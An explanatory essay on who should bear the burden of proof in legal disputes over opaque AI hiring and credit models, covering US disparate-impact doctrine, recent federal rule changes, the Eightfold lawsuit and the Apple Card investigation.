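# Who should bear the burden of proof about an opaque AI system's behaviour

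## What a burden of proof decides when a system is opaque

In law, the burden of proof determines who must bring evidence in a dispute and who loses if the evidence does not settle it. Courts have long applied it to debts, accidents and taxes. Courts and regulators now have to apply it to AI systems that rank job applicants, price loans or answer questions from the public. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning outsiders cannot check how they behave. When neither side can show what a system did, the burden of proof can decide the case by itself.

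Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July 2025 and received an automated rejection two days later. Both had applied through web pages tied to Eightfold AI, whose software scores candidates from 0 to 5 for employers. They sued Eightfold in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), makes its central claims "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something the plaintiff believes but cannot yet back up. Even the claim that Eightfold scored the women is made on this basis, as is the claim that it drew on their social media profiles and location data.

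Eightfold denies wrongdoing. As Kulp reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026), the company says it uses data that candidates share on purpose or its customers supply, and does not scrape social media. Nobody disputes that the software produces a score. The law firm Akin Gump's April case note, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), lists the suit in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that lets people see and correct reports that others compile about them, so the dispute is partly over whether applicants have a right to see what Eightfold compiled about them.

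### Two burdens, a standard and a presumption

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question at all. A party that fails to meet it can lose without a trial. *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* (2011) describes how this works in Missouri, where the judge rules as a matter of law and the fact-finder never considers the issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. The standard of proof is separate and sets how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil cases use "more likely than not", while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

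A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. Some presumptions follow what usually happens. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) gives two examples: courts presume that a mailed letter arrived and that a person missing without explanation for seven years is dead. Other presumptions depend on who has access to the evidence. If goods are damaged in a warehouse, courts presume that the keeper was careless, because the keeper is the one who can find out what happened. US discrimination law combines several of these devices and passes the burden between the two sides in three steps.

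The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) comes close to a controlled experiment on the burden of persuasion. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, argued that his Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate education plan. After a three-day hearing with ten witnesses, an administrative judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then put the burden on the district. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence exactly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court later put the burden back on the parents.

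The U.S. Department of Labor once resolved such ties in the other direction. Under its "true doubt" rule, a worker claiming benefits won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1994.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in *Schaffer*, thought true ties were very rare, and the majority agreed that few cases would be so evenly balanced. Judges can usually decide when the parties have called experts and filed more than fifty exhibits. That reasoning assumes a full record, but a case about an opaque system is more likely to fail because one side has almost nothing to file. If the record is empty, whoever bears the burden loses, as they would in a tie.

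The burden of proof also affects what a court can infer when a party presents no evidence. Hay and Spier model a lawsuit in which both sides have the same decisive evidence, such as an undisputed videotape, and each must decide whether to pay to present it. The side without the burden never presents the tape, even if it would help, because that side wins if neither presents it. The side with the burden presents the tape whenever it supports its case, so its silence amounts to an admission. A court can't draw that inference when the burden falls on an applicant rejected by a model, because she doesn't have the evidence. She stays silent whether the model treated her well or badly, and the company has no reason to present the evidence itself.

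### Secrecy, complexity and missing outcomes

Whether a court can fix this by ordering disclosure depends on why the system is opaque. Sometimes the company is simply keeping information secret. Eightfold, for example, knows what data it holds on Kistler and what score, if any, it gave her. Disclosure removes that kind of opacity if it covers the right records, but it may not. Pauline Kim, an employment law professor whom Kulp interviewed, expects the 1970 statute to provide only limited transparency even if courts apply it, and probably too little to ensure that hiring systems are fair.

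A company can also disclose everything about a system without helping the reader understand it. A large machine-learning model computes its output from millions of numbers or more, few of which mean anything on their own, and its engineers may be unable to say why one candidate got a 2 and another a 4. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the law professor Fagan (2025) treats complexity as a matter of cost. Testers can run many cases through a black box and compare the outputs without knowing how it works.

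That seems right for questions about groups, such as whether a system scores older applicants lower. It is less helpful to one person who wants to know why the system rejected her. An explanation a company produces afterwards also deserves some suspicion. Fagan imagines a university that picks its students by a hidden process and then searches its data for an innocent-looking formula that yields the same list. One of his remedies is to make the university announce its formula before it chooses anyone.

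Disclosure cannot help where nobody recorded the outcome. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. Eightfold says, in marketing quoted in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, that its scoring model learns from "real outcomes", such as which candidates got interviews, offers or hires. Those outcomes are employers' past choices, which cannot show that the rejected applicants would have done worse. To find out, somebody would have to pay to create the data, for instance by hiring some low-scoring applicants and following their work. Developers of new general-purpose AI models also lack outcome data for harms that have not happened yet.

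### What each rule costs

Suppose developers want to release 100 AI systems. Testing establishes whether 60 of them are harmful, but the evidence on the other 40 is inconclusive. Six of those 40 are harmful, though nobody can tell which.

| Rule | Harmful systems in use | Harmless systems held back |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities must prove harm | 6 | 0 |
| Developers must prove safety | 0 | 34 |

If *H* is the loss from one harmful system in use and *W* is the loss from withholding one harmless system, then making authorities prove harm leads to a loss of 6*H*, and making developers prove safety leads to a loss of 34*W*. Putting the burden on developers therefore leads to a smaller loss only if *H* is more than 34/6, or about 5.7, times *W*.

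The 60 settled systems don't affect the choice of rule. For the 40 inconclusive ones, the choice depends on the share *p* that is harmful, and the break-even ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*. Here *p* is 15%. If half of the 40 were harmful, the ratio would be 1, and if only one were, it would be 39. Two people can agree on how bad a harmful release would be and still disagree about the burden because their estimates of *p* differ, and *p* is hard to estimate when the systems are opaque.

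The sum also treats the 40 inconclusive cases as fixed, but the rule itself affects how many there are. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, observed that theories based only on how a court should decide under uncertainty had not explained very well why doubt should count against one party. Part of the answer must be that a burden gives the party who bears it a reason to investigate.

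If developers who have to prove safety pay for more tests, and those tests clear 20 of the 34 harmless systems, the rule holds back only 14. The break-even ratio then falls to 14/6, about 2.3, before counting the cost of the tests. If instead authorities who have to prove harm investigate harder and catch 3 of the 6 harmful systems, while developers do no extra testing, the ratio rises to 34/3, about 11.

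There is little evidence on how people respond to bearing the burden of proof. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also dissenting in *Schaffer*, pointed out that the school district designed a plan that suited the boy only after a court had given the district the burden. That is one case, and the district may have had other reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted that the burden might make schools spend more on preparing plans and presenting evidence, but noted that a hearing already cost them roughly $8,000 to $12,000 and that the statute left open whether additional money should go to litigation or to teaching.

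In Hay and Spier's model, who bears the burden of proof does not affect how careful a defendant is, because careless defendants lose either way. Hay and Spier do not claim that this holds in practice, and the result also depends on both sides having the evidence, which an opaque system prevents.

### Reasons for placing the burden on one side

By default, courts require whoever wants to change the present state of affairs to prove the case for changing it. How this applies is clear enough when a rejected applicant sues. It is much less clear for a new AI system, because the regulator who wants to halt its release and the developer who wants to release it are both seeking a change. The default can't be applied there until somebody decides what counts as the status quo.

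Access to evidence is often a reason to place the burden on the party that did not bring the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court said the Schaffers' most plausible argument was that, in fairness, a party should not have to establish facts that only its opponent knows. U.S. tax disputes follow that principle. The tax authority brings the claim, but the taxpayer bears the burden because he has the records.

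The Court still rejected the argument in *Schaffer*, because the statute let parents see every record the school held on their child and gave them the right to an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. Fagan reasons similarly about algorithms. He would leave the burden of finding a fairer model on plaintiffs, as long as they get data to test it on, because a company with that burden decides for itself when to stop looking and may profit from stopping early.

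The law can either move the burden of proof to the party with the evidence or require that party to disclose the evidence to the party with the burden. Disclosure works when a system is opaque because its details are secret. It also works when the system is opaque because it is complex, if the plaintiffs can afford testers. It doesn't work when the outcome data do not exist.

Hay and Spier put the question of access into a formula. If the aim is only to keep down the cost of litigation, the plaintiff should bear the burden when

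probability of wrongdoing × plaintiff's cost of proving it < probability of no wrongdoing × defendant's cost of disproving it.

In their example, people obey the law 90% of the time and evidence costs the plaintiff one and a half times what it costs the defendant. That gives 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 on the left and 0.9 on the right, so the plaintiff keeps the burden. If compliance stays at 90%, the burden shifts to the defendant once the plaintiff's costs exceed nine times the defendant's, which is easy to imagine when only the defendant can run the model.

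The burden can also shift to the defendant because of the initial facts of the case. If the plaintiff's costs are one and a half times the defendant's, those facts would have to be more than six times as likely to appear after wrongdoing as without it. Courts make a surgeon explain an instrument left inside a patient, which is a fact of this kind. An unsuccessful operation is not, because careful surgeons have them too, and a single job rejection seems closer to that case.

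The difficulty of proving a negative also affects who should bear the burden. Courts make a debtor prove payment because a debtor who has paid can produce a receipt, whereas a creditor has nothing to show that no payment came. The same reasoning helps AI developers when an authority wants proof that a system will never do harm, because no finite amount of testing can prove that. Even 3,000 independent trials that resemble real use and produce no failures would show only, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses.

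The objection is weaker when the law requires less than proof that a system will never fail. The law can instead require a failure rate below a set limit, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. An authority that must prove danger has an easier claim to prove, since one clear failure may be enough, but it still needs enough access to the system to find that failure.

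### Proof before release and proof after harm

In the United States, a drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration, mostly through clinical trials, that a medicine is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. If the trials leave serious doubt, the medicine stays off the market. This protects patients from bad drugs but sometimes delays good ones, and critics have attacked the agency both for approving bad drugs and for delaying good ones. The scheme is workable largely because trials produce the missing outcome data. Doctors give the drug to some patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to others, then compare the results.

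A court that hears a claim after harm decides a narrower question, about one event and the people it hurt. It can work from what happened, and harmless products are spared the delay. But it depends on someone having kept the records and on the injured person knowing there is something to complain about. According to *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, many applicants may not know that Eightfold exists. In Kistler's own applications, the company's name appeared in the web address.

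## How US discrimination law splits the burden between the parties

US discrimination law gives a rejected applicant two main ways to sue. She can allege disparate treatment, which requires proof that the employer or lender intentionally treated people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. She can also allege disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than others. Disparate impact suits opaque systems better because she does not have to prove intent.

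A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a specific practice caused a disparity.
2. The defendant proves business necessity, meaning that it needs the practice for a legitimate purpose such as predicting job performance.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that there is a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

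Fagan imagines a bank whose model predicts that divorced people will default more often. The model isn't given marital status. It uses a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts, which together predict default perfectly. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both lose all their predictive power, so they were only proxies for divorce. The bank can still defend the model, because avoiding bad loans is a legitimate purpose. The divorced applicants then need an alternative. In Fagan's example, the statistician finds that military service predicts default just as well and has no connection with marital status.

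Fagan admits that such a find is unlikely. It is impossible on his numbers, because if marital status fully explains default, nothing unconnected with marital status can also explain it. Less perfect alternatives may be common, though. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) cites research showing that many models can be about equally accurate and still produce different disparities. Finding a better one usually requires the lender's data.

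### Who has to prove business necessity

The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power employed 95 people at a power station in North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it kept Black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the departments that ran the plant. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, took effect on July 2, 1965. That same day, the company began to require new hires in the better departments to pass two aptitude tests in addition to holding a high school diploma. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

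The lower courts found no intent to discriminate behind Duke Power's tests and diploma rule, but the U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against the company. The Court held that Congress had "placed on the employer the burden of showing" that a requirement was related to the job, and Duke Power could not show it. White workers without diplomas who were hired before the rule were still doing their jobs well and winning promotions. This evidence existed because the company had once hired people its new rule would have rejected. An employer that has always screened applicants with the same model has no such record.

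Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court considered what an employer would have to show. Albemarle had hired an industrial psychologist shortly before trial to compare workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used, and partly because the scores matched the rankings in some groups of jobs but not others. A hiring model trained on managers' ratings raises the same doubt about what the ratings measured.

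The U.S. Supreme Court changed course in 1989 in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the employer had only a burden of production on business necessity and that the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers. If the evidence on business necessity was evenly balanced, the employer now won, whereas under *Griggs*, as many lawyers read it, the employer would have lost.

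Justice Byron White, who wrote for the majority, gave two main reasons. Plaintiffs normally carry the burden of persuasion in federal courts, including in intentional discrimination cases. He also feared that if any racial imbalance could force employers into an expensive defence of their methods, many would have no practical option but to adopt racial quotas, which Congress had rejected. The federal government has made much the same argument since 2025.

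Congress reversed the ruling on business necessity in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The employer must now "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which the Act defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. Congress exempted the *Wards Cove* lawsuit, so the cannery workers did not benefit from the change.

An employer that buys a hiring model has to justify a system somebody else built, which is a heavy burden, at least in theory. The developer may hold the only study of whether the scores predict anything, and even a good study usually covers only the people the employer hired. Without evidence, the employer loses, but only if the applicant has already proved the disparity.

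### The rule for age

Claims by older workers follow a different rule, because the 1991 Act changed Title VII but not the corresponding part of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers in Mississippi complained that their city had given proportionally larger raises to officers with less than five years' service, who tended to be younger. The Supreme Court accepted that older workers could sue over disparate impact, but these officers lost because they had challenged the pay plan as a whole without identifying a specific practice within it, and because the city's aim of matching starting pay in nearby cities was reasonable.

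The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer rely on a "reasonable factor other than age". An employer can meet that test even if a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well.

The Supreme Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) that an employer who defends a decision as based on a reasonable factor other than age must both produce evidence of that factor and persuade the court of it. The laboratory needed to cut staff, so managers scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and added points for years of service. Of the 31 people laid off, nearly all were at least 40. The Court placed both burdens on the employer because the law treats the reasonable factor as an exemption, and courts usually require whoever claims an exemption to prove it. The justices accepted that this would make some cases harder and costlier to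 defend, but said employers should take that complaint to Congress.

Those managers' scores were crude, but they raised the same problem as a model's. An employer who can't say why its software scores older people lower will struggle to prove that the reason was reasonable, though one with a sensible explanation wins more easily than it would under Title VII. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. Other courts have disagreed, and the issue matters a good deal for hiring software.

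### Can an opaque model count as one practice?

The 1991 Act kept another part of *Wards Cove*. Plaintiffs must show which particular practice caused the disparity, not just that the workforce is unbalanced. White thought this was fair because plaintiffs could get the employer's records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, and because federal guidelines required employers to keep records on the effects of their selection methods. A footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion weakens the second reason, because the guidelines exempted some seasonal jobs and the canneries ran only during the salmon season. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, said that proving the effect of each practice would be impossible in this case.

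Congress added an exception that lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff can show that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". That seems to describe a large machine-learning model well, because thousands of inputs interact and the effect of one may depend on all the others.

Plaintiffs may not need the exception for the model itself. A written test is one practice even though it contains many questions, and a court could treat a model's score the same way. An official memorandum on the 1991 Act gave a similar example from an earlier case, treating a state's combined use of height and weight limits to measure strength as one practice.

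If a court did insist on separating the parts, the exception would be awkward to use. A developer can often remove an input, retrain the model and see how the disparity changes, so the developer may be able to separate the parts when no one else can. The statute requires the plaintiff to prove that the parts can't be separated, which might itself take access to the model. A sensible court would probably ask whether the plaintiff could separate the parts using the evidence the defendant had disclosed, but the wording does not clearly require that.

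Treating a model as one practice also helps the defendant, because the employer can justify the score as a whole by showing that it predicts performance, even if one input creates a disparity without improving the prediction. The plaintiff would then have to show this by offering a model without that input as the alternative.

The exception matters more when the model is only part of the process. Suppose an employer asks applicants about their qualifications, ranks them with software, and then lets recruiters choose whom to call. A statistician can measure the effect of each stage separately only if the employer logged who passed it. If the employer kept only the final list of hires, the plaintiff has a decent case for treating the whole process as one practice. Even when the final numbers balance, the employer can't rely on them to defend an earlier stage that unfairly screens people out,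 as the Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

### Counting who was selected

To prove a disparity, plaintiffs compare how often each group succeeds. Under the commonly used four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate looks suspicious if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, so the Supreme Court cannot have approved it seven years earlier in *Griggs*, as Chien and colleagues say. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to pursue, and courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap.

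Suppose a model selects 120 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men. The rates are 12% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.60. To test for chance, a statistician divides the gap between the rates by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The overall selection rate is 320 out of 2,000, or 0.16, which gives

z = (0.20 − 0.12) / √(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.9

Courts have generally treated a z-score above about two or three as hard to explain by chance. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller pool and for a much larger pool with a narrower gap.

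| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | z | How often chance alone gives a gap this big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 4.9 | About 1 time in a million |
| 12 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.60 | 1.5 | About 1 time in 8 |
| 1,800 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 3.6 | About 1 time in 3,000 |

The same model could have produced the results in the first two rows. A plaintiff with records on 200 applicants might lose a case that she would win with records on 2,000. At these selection rates, she needs records on about 170 women and 170 men for z to reach 2. In the last row, the employer passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Chien and colleagues note that courts generally want practical as well as statistical significance, so a plaintiff might still lose on those figures.

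Access to data therefore decides many cases before anyone has to defend the model. A rejected applicant starts with only her own result. Each employer has results for its own applicants, while the developer may have results from hundreds of employers. This is one reason it matters whether applicants can sue the developer directly, as they are trying to do in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Plaintiffs also have to compare the right people. The cannery workers in *Wards Cove* relied on nonwhite workers' much larger share of the canning jobs than of other jobs. At one cannery, they made up 52% of the line workers but only 17% of new medical hires and 15% of new office hires. The U.S. Supreme Court said the proper comparison was with qualified people in the labour market, since most line workers were not applying to be doctors or accountants. With a hiring model, the two sides can disagree over who counts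 as qualified. An employer that cites the model's low scores as proof that rejected applicants were unqualified is assuming what it has to prove.

Records of race or sex may not exist. Allstate, an insurer that faced a lawsuit over its credit-based pricing, kept no record of its policyholders' race. Outside mortgages, US law mostly stops lenders from asking about race or sex. Investigators can use census data to estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates add errors. Mortgage lending is easier to study because federal law makes lenders report their decisions along with applicants' race and sex. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite research based on those public reports.

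### HUD's proposed defences for algorithms

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to change these burdens specifically for models. Landlords, lenders and insurers accused of disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act could have defeated a claim at an early stage in any of three ways:

- by listing the model's main inputs and showing that none was a close substitute for a protected trait and that the model predicted risk or served a similar valid aim
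- by showing that a recognized outside company that set industry standards had produced or maintained the model, and that they were using it as intended
- by showing that a neutral expert had tested the model and found it sound and free of such substitutes.

This had some merit, because a small landlord who buys a standard screening score cannot explain how it works and has little influence over it. HUD suggested that plaintiffs could sue the company responsible for the model instead. But that company might argue that it never made the housing decision, and the plaintiff could then have nobody to sue. Checking inputs one by one is also weak protection against a model that combines them. In Fagan's bank, a change of name might look harmless on its own but not when tested alongside marital status.

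HUD's final rule, issued in September 2020, replaced the three defences with a narrower one for practices meant to predict an outcome. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rule just before it was due to take effect, and in 2023 HUD went back to its 2013 regulation, which uses the ordinary three steps. In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal that regulation, according to the consumer-law group NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). Plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact suits over housing after a repeal, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them.

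### The federal retreat

HUD's repeal proposal is part of a wider campaign against disparate-impact liability. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026). In it, he told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close pending cases that rested only on disparate impact.

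One of the people affected was Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She had complained to the EEOC that Amazon's working conditions left drivers without proper access to toilets and that this hurt women more than men. In October 2025 she sued the agency, arguing in *Cross v. EEOC* that Title VII requires it to investigate the complaints it receives. Workers in her position can still sue their employer, but they lose an investigator who can demand the employer's records at public expense before they have to write a complaint good enough to survive in court. When software made the decision, that investigation may be more valuable to them than the right to sue.

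In June 2026, Justice Department lawyers concluded in an opinion for the EEOC that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The lawyers argued that a disparity should matter only as evidence of intent. A passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) would reserve liability for disparities that support "a strong inference of intentional discrimination". The opinion also rejects the guidelines' demand for formal studies of whether a selection method predicts job performance. According to Mondaq, it would treat common selection methods as presumptively lawful. That presumption would remove much of the burden Congress placed on employers in 1991.

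The worry about quotas is reasonable, because defending a hiring method is expensive and the cheapest protection against a lawsuit is to make hiring rates match across groups. But an employer whose method produces a disparity can still win with good evidence that the method works, and the 1991 Act forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex. The Act also explicitly requires the employer to prove business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with treating disparate impact as merely evidence of intent. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former EEOC officials called the opinion legally flawed and said it could mislead employers.

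An opinion from the Justice Department does not bind the courts. It also does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An employer that stopped testing its hiring software because of the opinion could have no evidence to offer if an applicant sued.

The federal government is nonetheless moving to withdraw the guidelines. Its personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its rules. The EEOC planned to rescind its main interpretive sections in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have come out by early December. Without the guidelines, plaintiffs could still offer selection rates and significance tests as evidence, because court decisions and the statute allow it. The EEOC (2026)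 has also proposed to stop collecting the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Those reports cover workforces, not applicants, so they can't prove what a hiring model did, but outsiders could use them to decide which employers to investigate.

### What is left of the effects test in credit

From 1977, Regulation B, which applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognized an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed this in a rule of April 22, 2026, and the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. A neutral criterion that stands in for a protected trait can still break the law, but only if somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people with that trait.

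That condition is hard to meet with a model. In Fagan's example, divorced applicants would have to prove that someone chose name changes to exclude them. If the software found the pattern by itself during training, there may be no such person. A plaintiff could perhaps show that the bank knew what the model was doing and kept it anyway, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

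The bureau relies mainly on the wording of the credit law, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits, whereas Title VII also bans practices that "adversely affect" employees because of those traits. The Supreme Court has relied on language of that kind to allow disparate-impact claims. NCLC answers that a Senate report from the time shows Congress modelled the credit law on the *Griggs* approach, and that Congress later amended the law several times without objecting to the effects test. Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, called the change an invitation to big companies to discriminate.

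The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. They did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, so it took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog for the lending industry, reported that the two sides were scheduled to file arguments until January 12, 2027. It predicted that the case would reach the Supreme Court and said the bureau could well win there. That seems plausible on the text alone, but the history supports the plaintiffs much more than the text does.

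Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home-related loans under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, they can ask a court to reject the bureau's reading, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's view of a statute. They can also turn to state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. A borrower's chance of challenging an opaque credit model now depends more on where she lives and what the loan is for.

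### Most cases end before anyone proves necessity

Even before the federal retreat, courts had few chances to apply the three steps to an algorithm. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and agency websites for US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and found 15. According to the full list in their survey, seven had settled by May 2025, five were pending and three had ended in other ways. The seven include the Navy Federal case, which Chien and colleagues describe elsewhere in the survey as ongoing, so there may be only six settlements.

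SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores people with housing vouchers. Allstate denied discriminating but agreed to a new pricing formula. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and promised to build a system to reduce differences in who saw housing advertisements. Each company changed its software without having to prove in court that it had needed the old version, and without the plaintiffs having to prove that a better one existed.

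Not all of the settlements were about disparate impact. The EEOC accused iTutor, a tutoring company, of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60, an explicit age limit that can be shown without statistics. The Federal Trade Commission used consumer-protection law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. The survey also leaves out confidential investigations and many lower-court cases, so seven out of 15 is not a national settlement rate.

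One of the pending cases had already been through a trial. Housing advocates and a mother in Connecticut sued CoreLogic over how its software for checking prospective tenants' criminal records affected Black and Latino applicants. The trial judge ruled for the company on the housing discrimination claims, largely because landlords, not CoreLogic, decided whom to accept.

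## The Apple Card investigation

A regulator can often get the evidence that a rejected applicant lacks. When customers accused Goldman Sachs of giving women lower credit limits on the Apple Card, the New York State Department of Financial Services obtained data from the bank and tested the bank's credit decisions. The department found no unlawful discrimination and gave its reasons in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

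### A limit 20 times higher

Apple and Goldman launched the card in August 2019, and Goldman made the credit decisions. On November 7, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses own most property in common. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that he too had received much better terms than his wife.

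Jamie Heinemeier Hansson wrote in *About the Apple Card* (2019) that she had a higher credit score than her husband, had held credit in the US for far longer, and had never paid late. Apple Card staff told her, "It's just the algorithm." A manager then raised her limit to match his, without any real explanation. Within days of the complaints, Goldman reviewed both couples' files and matched both women's limits to their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing.

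The increases don't prove that the first decisions were wrong, because Goldman had an obvious interest in ending a public row. More stories from couples could not have settled the matter either. *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) describes a reporter whose limit was nearly three times her husband's.

Goldman's main defence was that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it made its decisions. In RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), Osonde Osoba called this a weak argument, because a model can treat groups differently without being told who belongs to which. Osoba thought Goldman should have compared its results for different groups.

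Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Goldman Sachs to bear the whole burden of proof. In Bloomberg's *Elizabeth Warren Slams Goldman Over Apple Card Bias Allegations* (2019), she said that the company had to disclose how the algorithm was designed and what effect it had, and that "if they can't do it, then they need to pull it down." The New York regulator left the card on the market and investigated. PaymentsJournal quoted the regulator's spokeswoman as saying that discriminatory results break New York law whether or not anyone intends them.

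### What the department collected

The department relied on five kinds of evidence:

- several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple
- interviews with witnesses and with applicants who had complained
- its own statistical analysis of Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints
- Goldman's internal programme for complying with fair-lending law
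- Goldman's explanation of its decision about each person who had complained to the department.

Investigators found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman deliberately judged them by a different standard. The statistical analysis found no violations either. The bank could attribute every complainant's result to factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

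Goldman supplied most of this evidence, so the department's own analysis matters most, even though it used the bank's data. The fair-lending programme is harder to weigh because the department accepted that the programme ensured the model did not use prohibited traits and would not produce a disparate impact, but published none of the test results.

Such programmes vary considerably. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a fair-lending team, but the teams used different tests and thresholds. One lender considered a model low-risk if its predictions did not widen the existing gap in default rates between groups. At several firms, business executives could ignore the team's advice. Goldman's programme may have been much stricter, but its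 existence does not show that it was.

### What the regression compared

The department used regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. If the result is the credit limit, a simple version is

limit = a + b × credit score + c × income + … + d × woman

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The number *d* is the difference between women's and men's limits when everything else in the formula is equal. This is a conditional disparity. A raw disparity is the difference between all women and all men, with no adjustment. The department reported that women and men "with equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes, which is a finding about the conditional disparity.

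The two can differ greatly. Suppose a bank gives cards to 1,000 women and 1,000 men and bases each person's credit limit only on the length of their credit history.

| Credit history | Women | Men | Women's average limit | Men's average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 600 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Short | 700 | 400 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | $5,100 | $7,200 |

The average woman's limit is 71% of the average man's, a raw disparity of $2,100. More of the women have short credit histories, perhaps because the family mortgage is in the husband's name. Women and men with credit histories of the same length get the same limit, so the conditional disparity is zero, and a regression that controls for length of history will show no disparity.

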